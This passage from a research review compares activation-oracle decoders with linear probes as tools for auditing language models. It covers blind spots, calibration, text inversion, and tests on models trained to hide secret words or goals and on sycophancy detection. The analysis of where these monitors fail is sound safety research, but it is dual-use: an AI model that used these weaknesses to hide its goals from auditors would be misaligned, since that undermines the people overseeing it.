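In another test, one subject model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets. When this model gave hints, the leaf oracle assigned "leaf" an average probability of 0.011, compared with 0.060 for the original oracle. The moon oracle assigned "moon" an average of 0.143, compared with the original's 0.320. The blind spot therefore depends on the oracle's training, not on the subject model. The paper says the moon oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but its figures are 0.143 for "moon" and 0.069 for "leaf".

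These results cover one base model and five words. The researchers also inserted activations at layer 18 without rescaling them, while Karvonen and colleagues inserted theirs after the second layer, so the blind spots might differ with the original method.

### One set of weights for many questions

Unlike a set of separate probes, a decoder uses the same weights for every question, so training can improve some answers and make others worse. Similarly, a low-rank probe can lose a target when an unrelated one takes up the direction it needed. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles trained on one group of tasks at a time forgot the tasks outside the current group. They recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks.

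Good results on four targets don't guarantee that a decoder can report a fifth. If a decoder reports no hidden goal, an auditor needs to know whether it would have reported one that was there. She can check this by testing the decoder on models known to have hidden goals. It also seems safer to train the decoder on the original model and apply it to fine-tuned versions, as Karvonen and colleagues did, than to train it on the suspect model.

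### Decoders compared with linear probes

When a target is known in advance and labels are available, a decoder seems to have little advantage in accuracy over a linear probe. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, and these oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them.

The probes also take far less computation. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and training one for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours of processor time on the newer H200. Running an eight-billion-parameter oracle takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, while twenty linear probes on a vector of 4,096 entries take about 160,000. This makes probes much better suited to checking every token of every reply. However, an oracle can answer questions for which nobody has collected labels, including open-ended ones such as why a model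 is about to revise its reasoning.

Decoders can also be badly calibrated, meaning that their stated certainty doesn't match how often they are right. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, one oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, so its scores distinguished the two cases much better than its written answers did. Linear probes can have bad thresholds too, but they always output a score.

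*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on four oracles playing Taboo. Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was useless for all four, and one gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was the share of twenty sampled answers that agreed.

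When the auditor could list the 20 possible words, scoring each one directly worked best and more than doubled one oracle's accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to excluding generic answers such as "secret", which compete with the right word in free text. But using a list makes the decoder less flexible, because someone has to choose the possible answers in advance, as with probes.

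Requiring sampled answers to agree makes them more reliable but leaves most questions unanswered. In Bauer and colleagues' Taboo test, accuracy was 46.6% without a filter and 94.3% when they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, which were 19.4% of the total. Agreement may not reveal errors that an oracle makes consistently. In one of Bersia and Gaintseva's examples, the leaf oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86 but "leaf" only 0.28.

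### Answers that don't come from the activations

A decoder asked for someone's favourite food might guess "pizza" from the question alone, because pizza is popular. A decoder can also recover the input text from the activations and answer using what it learned in its own training, which researchers call text inversion. For example, if it recovers the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy" and is asked whether the statement is true, it can answer "No" from its training in geography, even if the subject model's activations don't encode truth. Guessing and text inversion can both make a property seem to be encoded in the activations when it isn't, and the shuffled labels and untrained networks used to test probes don't rule them out.

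A researcher can measure how much a model is guessing by asking it the same questions without activations, or with activations from an unrelated example. Karvonen and colleagues report neither test for their trained oracles, but they balanced the yes/no answers, so always answering "No" would score 50%. Giving the same activations to an untrained model doesn't replace these tests, since that model may fail only because it hasn't learned the format.

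Bersia and Gaintseva come closer to testing whether oracles rely on the activations, because they include unrelated prompts. When subject models that had been trained only on hints answered arithmetic or factual questions, no oracle named the secret word. The question alone therefore wasn't enough to produce the right word, so the high scores on hints must have depended on the activations.

To control for text inversion, a test must ask about information that isn't in the text. PersonaQA, a test from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), fine-tunes a model on facts about fictional people and then gives it only a name. According to Karvonen and colleagues, LatentQA decoders did not do significantly better than chance on the original test.

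Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the facts between people in their own version, so that a decoder couldn't guess someone's country or favourite food from the name. The open models' oracles scored about 14%, compared with 5% for untrained models. Claude Haiku's oracle reached 35%, but training it on more tasks made no clear difference. The low scores may be partly due to the subject models, which correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people but only about 55% of yes/no questions.

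Bauer and colleagues added a test that uses the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answer changes meaningfully. A decoder that only reconstructs those tokens would fail. Bersia and Gaintseva's fixed replies work similarly, because every subject model processes the same words. The original oracle's 68% in that test is therefore better evidence that it reads activations than its 94% on hints.

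The most demanding comparison is with a second model trained on the same questions but given the subject's text instead of its activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the second model performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider the result strong evidence. If it held for every task, an oracle would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text, though it could still help identify which activations contain a given piece of information.
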